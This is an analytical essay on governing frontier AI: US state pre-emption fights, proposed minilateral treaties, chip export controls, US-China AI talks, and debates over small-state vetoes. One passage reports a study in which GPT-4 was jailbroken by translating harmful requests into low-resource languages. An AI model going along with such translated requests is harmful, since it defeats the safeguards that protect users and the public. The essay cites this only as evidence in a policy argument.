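Companies that dislike state rules can also ask Congress to override them, a power known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funding.

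Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. But pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation without that authority. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

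In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators opposed the pre-emption, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, who said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

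Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed turning these rules into a national floor, which would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would bind developers in every state, but it would not give companies the single rulebook that Schruers wants.

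The November elections improved the prospects for a legal floor. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The White House accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

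## Proposals for a small-group agreement on frontier AI

American and European laws cannot stop a developer in another country from training a dangerous model there. A treaty among all countries could, but it would give each of them a chance to refuse. Several researchers have therefore designed minilateral agreements, which need only the few states whose participation matters most.

### The draft led by the United States and China

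The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some 2025 models already exceeded. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year.

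Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join eventually, but only the United States and China are essential at the start.

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes, and each council member could veto its decisions. The council itself would act only by consensus. Either country alone could therefore block:

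- a change to the training thresholds that lasts more than thirty days
- the budget and the appointment of the technical body's director
- the admission of a third country to the council
- any training run above 10²² operations in a member state, because an American and a Chinese inspector must each approve it in writing

Two members can agree more easily than a larger council could, but no majority can override either founder.

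The consensus rule looks most damaging for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The council must approve each one, so the United States could apparently block visits to American sites, and China could block visits to Chinese ones. MIRI modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop them. To compensate, the draft relies partly on each country's own intelligence services.

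If the council can't agree on a new threshold, the old one stays. This favours a member that wants more capable AI, since a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The research ban should slow that trend, but if some research continued despite the ban, such a member could get more capable AI just by vetoing each tighter threshold and waiting.

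Only members could own or operate the AI chips and factories that the agreement places under supervision. Outsiders would face export controls and then sanctions, and members could escalate to disrupting a project by other means, possibly including force. A country that left would become an outsider and lose its right under the treaty to those chips. This would deter a small country much more than the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which makes some of its own.

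Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers itself bound by, admitting inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan's government would then have no vote in an agreement that depends on its factories.

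### Four other designs

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. Training would continue, but developers that exceed a computing power threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks became unacceptable. A government may find this easier to accept than a ban, because it can hope that the institutes never call for a pause.

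The dispute is then over how to decide on a pause. Suppose ten institutes each have a 90% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If all ten must agree, they will pause for a real danger only 35% of the time. If any one of them can order a pause, a false alarm will stop everyone 65% of the time when there is no danger. Requiring six of the ten to agree almost eliminates both problems, as long as the institutes judge independently. They would not be independent if they took instructions from their governments.

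In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies, for their oversight of civilian AI. Members would refuse goods that AI had contributed to if they came from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling chips to those jurisdictions. No particular country has to consent before the others start.

One precedent the proposals cite is the Financial Action Task Force, whose roughly 40 members assess how well more than 200 jurisdictions fight money laundering. Pakistan, which was on its list of countries under closer monitoring from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of laws to get off it. But the task force decides by consensus, and it has not blacklisted Russia despite repeated requests from Ukraine. An AI certifier would probably also find it easier to fail a country like Pakistan than a great power.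 It would have to limit which goods it covered, since most exporters will soon use AI somewhere in their business.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an agreement that would start with the United States and the allies that control the supply of AI chips. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. Sharing benefits would give countries without AI companies a reason to join, which an export ban alone would not.

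Middle powers could also start an agreement without either leader. In 2025 Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed that these countries form a coalition and use their combined trade to deter any country, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. Each new member would add to the pressure. Early members would be the most exposed to retaliation, for the same reason that small clubs struggle to impose penalties.

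| Design | Whose consent starts it | Who decides afterwards | What outsiders face | What a leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China | The two, by consensus | No supervised chips, then sanctions | Its right to those chips |
| Conditional treaty | The states with leading developers | A network of safety institutes | Little, unless members add trade limits | Its say in when to pause |
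| Certification | Any states with large enough markets | An international organisation | Limits on AI-related trade | Its certificate |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and allied chip suppliers | The members | No chips for unsafe projects | Its share of benefits and chips |
| Middle powers | A group of them | The members | Trade pressure, even on superpowers | Trade with the members |

Governments have put part of the *Chips for Peace* proposal into practice. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under an American initiative called Pax Silica. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI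 technology. The declaration aims to secure supplies, so it includes something like O'Keefe's controls on outsiders but not his limits on the members' own developers.

### Why control of chips might be enough

All five designs leave some countries outside at first, and most rely on restricting access to chips to keep those countries from training dangerous models. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and no country makes the best ones alone. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them. In Taiwan, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and Japanese companies are the leading suppliers of several of the chemicals and tools used to make them.

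An outsider needs every one of these steps, so members can stop it by withholding any one of them. If they also stop their cloud companies from renting it computing power, it cannot train a frontier model, whether or not it signs the agreement. A handful of governments can therefore do what would otherwise require the consent of nearly all of them.

How well this works depends on how large a model the group wants to prevent.

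**Efficient training.** DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 chips, far fewer than the leading American companies were using. Better methods could eventually make even small clusters dangerous. At half their top speed, 16 H100 chips would take about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. Members would benefit from the new methods too, so an outsider might never catch the leaders, but it could still reach any fixed level of danger. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips.

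The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s running together at half speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours. Nobody could combine them all that way in practice, but a ban at that level clearly can't work if many chips are smuggled.

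Rental matters more for keeping China behind the American frontier. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. New American rules in November 2026 targeted both. Even if the rules worked perfectly and China found no substitutes, it would still have about 60% of the forecast total.

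**Stockpiles.** CSIS estimated in 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC, largely through intermediaries, before the authorities closed that route. Export controls do not affect chips already in a country. MIRI proposes that members find them through intelligence, inspections and records of power use, since even a small hidden share of the world's chips could be enough for a banned training run.

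China's production of AI chips is far from matching American supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's, and that the figure would fall to 4% in 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But he also described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could buy under licence, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own supply. China has less to fear from losing access to chips it is already choosing not to buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, though it was unlikely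 to produce working chips before 2028, and perhaps not until 2030.

A group without China could slow Chinese training but not prevent it. Huawei alone planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chips in 2026, far more than a training run at MIRI's threshold needs. China could also sell chips to other countries outside the group. The group could much more plausibly prevent training in most other countries, which have no chip industry and few chips, at least until efficient training makes small clusters dangerous.

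### Fewer members, more valuable vetoes

A treaty built on the chip supply chain can lose few members and still work, whereas a treaty that takes effect once any sixty states ratify it does not depend on any particular state.

| Outside the group | What it could sell to other outsiders | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, finished chips and cloud computing | At once |
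| Taiwan | Finished chips | Within months |
| China | Its own slower chips | Within months |
| South Korea | Fast memory, a serious shortage for Chinese chipmakers | Within a year or so |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines for new factories | After several years |
| Japan | Chemicals and other chipmaking tools | After several years |

These six differ in their power to hold out. For the first few years, the group could manage without the Netherlands, because an outsider with Dutch machines would still have to learn to run a factory. If the agreement has to last for decades, the Netherlands becomes nearly as important as Taiwan. The timings in the table are rough guesses, but their order helps a negotiator decide whose consent is worth making concessions for.

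Washington can also work around its allies' refusal, because American export rules apply to many foreign products made with American technology, and ASML builds a key part of its most advanced machines in California. The allies still bargained when they had the chance. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. Chinese companies used the time to stock up, and in the third quarter of 2023 they accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales.

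Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten countries that signed the November declaration. A middle-power coalition would have a related problem. It would want to withhold Japanese and South Korean technology from the United States, but both countries have joined Washington's initiative.

China also has leverage over suppliers. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times. A group that excluded China would have to build its chips with materials that China could withhold.

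Suppose the United States and China each had an 80% chance of agreeing and the other four members each had a 90% chance, all independent. If all six had to join, the agreement would start 42% of the time. If only the United States and China had to join, it would start 64% of the time. This is a good reason for MIRI to begin with two, though critics can fairly object that two powers would then govern everyone else. But 80% is far too high for today. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance, the agreement would start at most 1% of the time, however few other members had to join.

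### Who can end it

In a group of two, a single withdrawal ends the agreement. Finke examined past treaties on arms control and the environment, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state can leave.

Under article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without its own rule on termination ends only when all the parties consent, so any one of them can veto ending it. Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that does not mention it, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A government that expects its view of AI to change may refuse to sign on those terms.

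Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits. He gives most weight to accuracy (whether a condition tracks the real level of risk), followed by sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. A council of experts might track the risk better. But one government may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want outside experts to settle the matter. Finke suggests that the council could judge progress on narrower problems, such as proving that an AI system will stay within set limits.

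Who holds the veto depends on whether the limits continue or expire by default. MIRI's proposed limits last until the council agrees to lift them, so the member that most wants to keep them can do so by refusing. If the limits instead had a fixed term and required a joint decision to extend, the member that most wants to be free of them could let them expire. A cautious government would prefer the first rule and a confident one the second, but the agreement would need both to sign.

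Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which is fairly short and would rank at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. He also thinks that sudden progress by a lagging outsider could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which article 62 accepts as grounds for leaving. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had planned for such an outsider could hardly claim surprise. An explicit clause allowing withdrawal in that case would be safer.

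### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new dialogue in September 2026. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the new dialogue. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue the talks, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

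Such a channel requires much less than a treaty, but the two sides still have to define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. He said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would last only if both could protect sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). California already requires such reports, but the United States has no federal rule.

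China appears to want more from the talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims after the September summit. The two sides would define and grade serious AI risks, set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report, and let more countries take part in AI governance. The last aim fits poorly with a two-member council. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry likewise objected to closed and exclusive groupings when the United States announced its supply chain declaration in November.

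By mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and officials still relied on direct contact. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November.

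The United States tightened its chip controls in the same month. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. It nevertheless extended its pause on mineral export curbs against the United States on 24 November. The Straits Times reports that the two presidents were to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

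China's restraint kept the talks going, but the chip controls make a joint agreement harder to design. A threat to withhold chips can persuade a country to join only if joining would restore its access to them. The United States restricts chips to stay ahead of China, and Bessent has said it will continue to do so. MIRI's draft would let China own supervised chips as a member, so the United States would have to give up much of the purpose of its current policy.

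### Do only a few people need to agree?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that slowing AI down does not require many people to agree. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* disputes the idea that coordination must mean something like a world government forcing every country to keep a promise it would rather break. Societies have held back many tempting technologies by other means, including norms, regulation and researchers' own restraint. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and geneticists' 1970s pause on some of their own experiments.

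She also doubts that AI is an ordinary arms race, because a country that won the race to uncontrollable AI would be destroyed along with the loser instead of gaining a weapon it could use. Leaders who believed this would stop without a treaty.

Illustrative numbers show when her argument works. Suppose a country gains 1 by building superintelligence first and safely, loses 2 if its rival does, and loses 10 in a catastrophe. If its rival has stopped and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, continuing alone has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the country continues. At 20%, the expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so it stops too. Above the break-even point of about 9%, two leaders who agreed about the danger and could see that the other had stopped would both prefer to stop.

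But if the rival keeps racing, the country may do better to race as well, even at 20%. It would face the same risk of catastrophe either way and might at least win. Persuading two governments is therefore enough only if each can check on the other, and verification involves many more people, from inspectors to data-centre engineers.

Sceptics of AI treaties mostly dispute that the leaders will ever see the danger that way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks US-China relations may not allow much more than September's modest results, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which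 he called "almost completely good".

Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, has likewise rejected limits on AI development based on "one fear or another". SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what worries MIRI, so he and MIRI may disagree less about which systems are dangerous than about whether to stop development before anyone has built one.

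Grace and the sceptics can both be right, since she describes how many people would have to change their minds and the sceptics doubt that those people will. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel would be one such measure once it works.

Relying on a few people also makes an agreement easy to undo. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators could block it. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it. Xi is widely expected to win a fourth term in 2027, while Trump's term ends in January 2029, so any deal between them would soon depend on Trump's successor.

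## Sovereign equality and the case for small-state vetoes

An agreement among a few powerful states is easier to reach because most governments have no say in it. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a council of two would govern AI training for everyone. Governments outside such a group can appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power. Small states made that appeal at two conferences that designed world institutions, with very different results.

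### The Hague, 1907, and San Francisco, 1945

At the Hague peace conference of 1907, which 44 states attended, the United States, Britain and Germany proposed a permanent court of 17 judges to settle disputes between states. Eight great powers would always have a judge each, and the other 36 states would take turns in the remaining nine seats. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil answered that equal states must have equal rights to appoint judges, and many smaller states agreed. The great powers thought a court with 44 judges would be unworkable. Because the conference needed near-unanimity, it could only recommend a draft that didn't say how to choose the judges, and the court never opened.

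The League of Nations solved the problem after the First World War. To join its new court, a judge needed a majority both in the League's Assembly, where every member had one vote, and in its Council, where the great powers had permanent seats. Five of the first eleven judges came from the great powers of 1907, nearly the same share as under the plan Brazil had defeated. But these judges had to win an election, and no state had a lower legal rank than another. Two of the eleven came from Latin America, including Barbosa, who died before he could sit. The delay of about fifteen years probably did only modest harm, since states would still have had to agree to bring their disputes to the earlier court.

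At San Francisco in 1945, fifty states negotiated the Charter of the United Nations. The great powers had already agreed that each permanent member of the Security Council could veto the Council's decisions. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition. His proposal to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto got 10 votes, with 20 against and 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the Charter as he told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would have destroyed the Charter too.

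The small states had enough votes to reject the veto, because decisions at the conference needed a two-thirds majority. But the Charter could enter into force only if all five permanent members ratified it, so rejecting the veto would probably have left the small states with no organisation, or one without the great powers. They accepted the veto in return for membership and an equal vote in the General Assembly. They also won a wider remit for the Assembly and a promise to consider reviewing the Charter after ten years, though the review conference has never met.

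The equal votes proved more useful than the promised review. In 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965.

Brazil could risk refusing in 1907 because small states could manage without the court. In 1945, small states had just been through a world war and needed the organisation at least as much as the great powers did. They had the votes to block an agreement, but this gave them little bargaining power because they were unwilling to go without one.

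### Five arguments for consent

Besson recounts in *Consenting to International Law* that lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries modelled treaties on private contracts. Most philosophers no longer find that analogy convincing, but there are better arguments for requiring consent.

A veto protects the state that holds it from burdens imposed by others, as Buchanan and Tullock argued. In *The Significance of State Consent*, Follesdal calls this benefit non-domination, meaning a lower risk that others will arbitrarily decide what a state may do.

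A government usually knows more than foreign negotiators about how a rule might harm its farms, languages or courts. Pavel, who criticises the present system, describes a related anti-paternalist principle that states are the best judges of which rules serve their own citizens.

*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) gives the most developed version of the argument from self-government. Besson argues that voters can hold a national government to account, but there is no world electorate, and a majority vote among states is no substitute for one because states are not equal individuals. Requiring each democratic state's consent is, on this view, the best available way to give its people an equal voice.

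Besson also argues that equal consent helps small and weak states resist domination by large states or coalitions. A state without a significant army or market may have little to bargain with except its consent. Follesdal says that requiring consent can make bargaining somewhat fairer, but he warns that it also lets states cause deadlock just to get a larger share.

States should be more willing to comply with rules they have accepted. Follesdal explains this obligation with what he calls a principle of non-manipulation. When a state consents, it deliberately leads others to rely on its future conduct, and it wrongs them if it then breaks its word. Consent therefore makes states more predictable, provided others believe the signal.

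Follesdal adds that equal rights of consent express equal status. This supports vetoes less than it seems to because, as he notes, equal status requires only that every state be able to refuse on the same range of subjects. States that all gave up their veto on a subject would still be equal. The Security Council veto does not meet this requirement, because five states have it and the rest do not.

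### What the critics answer

Giving each state one vote gives people in small states far more power than people in large ones. India has about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000. The 65 smallest members of the UN, with roughly 1% of the world's population, could defeat a proposal that needed two-thirds of the members. Many governments also never face a free election, so their refusal may protect only the people in office. Besson accepts this and would let only democratic states exempt themselves from an otherwise legitimate rule by refusing consent. Follesdal disagrees, because people living under a dictatorship also have an interest in freedom from foreign domination. Besson's limit would also be hard to apply, since someone would have to decide which states count as democratic, and the governments judged undemocratic would not accept the decision.

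A general right to refuse protects strong states too. At the same 1907 conference, Germany and eight others stopped a treaty on compulsory arbitration that 32 states supported. Pavel gives more recent examples from the Security Council. The Council approved no-fly zones over Bosnia and Libya, but Chinese and Russian vetoes prevented one over Syria. It referred Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court but has never referred a permanent member.

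Refusal can also harm other states. In a footnote, Guzman describes a country that pollutes a river flowing into its neighbour. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, treaty law lets the upstream country continue, so the downstream country has to plead with it or pay it to stop. General customary rules may still limit the pollution. Pavel points out that the argument against paternalism doesn't help the polluter, because a rule against harming others is not for the polluter's own good. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who argued that without common laws people would disagree about where their rights end, the strong would impose their own answer, and nobody could be sure that others would show restraint. States are in a similar position when each may decide for itself what its sovereignty covers.

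Formal equality also does little to protect states from pressure. Brazil, India and other countries faced threats of reduced access to American markets if they opposed the new intellectual property rules at the WTO. The United States later threatened to withdraw aid from countries that would not promise to refrain from surrendering its personnel to the International Criminal Court. Pavel notes that most legal systems would treat consent obtained this way as invalid. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, quote the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on a software licence: "One cannot afford to be out, and one cannot afford to leave."

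This is good evidence that consent protects weak states poorly, but it doesn't show that voting would protect them better. Before the shipping vote of October 2025, the United States threatened states that had a vote. Pavel concedes that majority rule would reproduce the imbalance of power unless states first had secure basic rights, as minorities do under a national constitution.

Guzman replies that a high rate of compliance is a poor goal in itself. States would comply perfectly with a rule that people must breathe oxygen, but the rule would change nothing. The ban on war crimes is worth having even though armies often break it, as long as it reduces the number of crimes. States also break rules they have accepted, such as the WTO's intellectual property rules, where compliance has been a major problem.

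The argument from local knowledge is the strongest, but it supports a right to be heard rather than a veto. A government can supply information as long as the others have to listen, even if it cannot stop them from acting.

### When powerful states go around the rule

A strict consent rule may leave small states worse off by pushing decisions elsewhere. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examines competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. It finds that international law still depends largely on consent, but that governments increasingly work around it through informal bodies and unilateral action. In those cases, consent matters less and the hierarchy among states is often more pronounced.

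Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, agrees that power and rank are returning. He expects most influence to go to those who understand the complicated ways international norms now emerge. That would put countries whose foreign ministries have only a few lawyers at a disadvantage.

Benvenisti and Downs doubt that weaker states lose much when their consent is no longer required, because in their view consent never seriously hindered powerful states and mainly made submission look voluntary. They think open dominance may even help weaker states, since powerful ones then have to answer critics and explain their policies. The UN provides some evidence for this. Since 2022, following an initiative led by Liechtenstein, the General Assembly has met to debate every veto in the Security Council. These debates have not overturned a veto, though, and being able to demand reasons does little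 to make up for losing the power to refuse.

Krisch's account is the more worrying for small states. Brazil's refusal in 1907 worked because the great powers had no other way to create a world court. When great powers can achieve their aims outside the formal body, a small state's veto there blocks only what that body would have done.

### Bolivia and Russia in the climate talks

Much of the dispute concerns two rights that are easy to confuse: a state's right not to be bound by a rule it rejects, and a right to stop everyone else from adopting it. Besson's argument supports the right not to be bound, because on her account refusal exempts only the state that refuses. The UN climate talks show what happens when a chair denies a state the right to block.

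The parties to the 1992 climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a few countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, stopped the conference from adopting an accord that a group of leaders had negotiated. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to a package that recorded countries' pledges to cut emissions and created a Green Climate Fund. Its negotiator, Pablo Solón, said the pledges were so weak that they could allow about 4°C of warming. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, had his objection recorded and declared the package adopted. She said that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto.

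The pledges were voluntary, so Bolivia kept its right not to be bound. But Bolivia objected that other countries would do too little, and its own right to opt out could not protect its glaciers from their emissions. A veto would not have protected them either, because blocking a weak agreement does not produce a stronger one. At most, Bolivia could have used the threat of a veto to bargain for larger cuts, but the big emitters could have made the same pledges outside the UN.

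At Doha in December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted an amendment extending it to 2020. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine objected to new limits on their spare emission allowances, but the Qatari chair, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, gavelled the decisions through while Russia's delegate was trying to get the floor. Russia had already declined a target for the new period. The amendment could not bind any state that didn't accept it, and it needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties to enter into force. Overruling Russia sped up the amendment's adoption but not its entry into force, which came on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

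The two decisions had different effects on trust. Delegates in Cancún gave Espinosa a standing ovation, and many credited her with restoring confidence in the talks after Copenhagen. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but stayed in the negotiations. After Doha, the three objectors took their complaint to the next round of talks, in Bonn in June 2013. They refused to approve the agenda of one of the two permanent negotiating bodies unless it included a discussion of how the parties take decisions, so that body did no work during the two-week session.

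Procedure probably explains part of the difference. Espinosa had consulted widely and let Bolivia speak before she ruled, whereas Russia was allowed to speak only after the decision. But Russia was also stronger than Bolivia and had two allies, so we cannot tell from these cases how much procedure mattered.

The precedent can also hurt the countries it was meant to help, because a chair who may decide when an objection is too weak to count can use that power against poor countries as easily as against Russia. In Baku in November 2024, the chair gavelled through a goal for rich countries to lead in raising $300 billion a year in climate finance. India, which considered the sum far too small, had asked to speak before the decision. Its delegate complained afterwards that the outcome had been stage-managed.

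### Who asks for a say on AI

In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. The seven G7 countries had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

Governments have used the language of sovereign equality in response. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' progress. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN, with respect for national sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries. In these statements, the governments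 demand representation, technology and help building expertise, but not a veto for each state. China also has its own interest in the principle, since an exclusive group that controlled chips would mainly be aimed at China.

Marie-Therese Png argued in a 2022 paper that people from the Global South can contribute more than representation, by challenging rules that exclude them, identifying risks that others miss and offering different models of governance. A 2023 Brown University study supports her point about risks. The researchers got GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to respond to harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The same requests worked less than 1% of the time in English. A South African regulator would have had more reason than an American one to test the model in Zulu.

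Png also warns that inclusion can leave the underlying harms in place. This is a serious objection to offering excluded countries only seats, because a government may sit on every committee and still be unable to get a foreign company to fix its model.

### Protecting small states without a veto

| Remedy | Example | What a small state gains | What it still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double majority | Judges of the International Court of Justice need a majority in both the Assembly and the Security Council | A group of small states can block | The others can outvote it when it is alone |
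| Guaranteed seats | Developing countries hold 12 of 24 seats on the Green Climate Fund's board, including one for small islands | A regular say in decisions | Its representative may be from another country |
| Compensation | The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries | Money to cover its costs | Donors may pay late or too little |
| Sunset clause | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years | A later chance to reconsider | Powerful states get the same chance |
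| Right of exit | The Kyoto Protocol, on a year's notice | Freedom from the rule | Harm from others, and retaliation for leaving |

A double majority comes closest to replacing the veto. Suppose a rule needs the votes of two-thirds of UN members, which together must have at least half of the world's population. The seven most populous countries have just over half of the population, but they would still need the votes of 122 more states. The 129 smallest countries make up two-thirds of the members, but they have less than a tenth of the population, so they could not pass a rule alone. No single state could block a proposal. Elections to the International Court of Justice, which require a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, show that a double majority can restrain a great power. In 2017 India's candidate led in the Assembly and Britain's led in the Council. After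 repeated ballots Britain withdrew, and the court had no British judge for the first time.

A double majority protects groups of countries, but it can leave a single country unprotected. If a rule would ruin one small country and suit its neighbours, the neighbours will vote for it. Compensation works better in that case, as long as money can make up for the loss and the donors pay. At Cancún, rich countries confirmed a promise to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but according to the OECD they first reached that figure in 2022. Money also cannot replace the land an atoll loses to the sea.

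A sunset clause would have given the small states of 1945 more bargaining power than the review they were promised. If the Security Council's powers had lapsed after ten years, the permanent members would have needed the other states' consent to renew them. But any one of the five could also have refused to renew them and ended the arrangement, so the small states would have risked losing an organisation they wanted. Sunset clauses suit a small state best when powerful states have the greatest need for the rule to continue.

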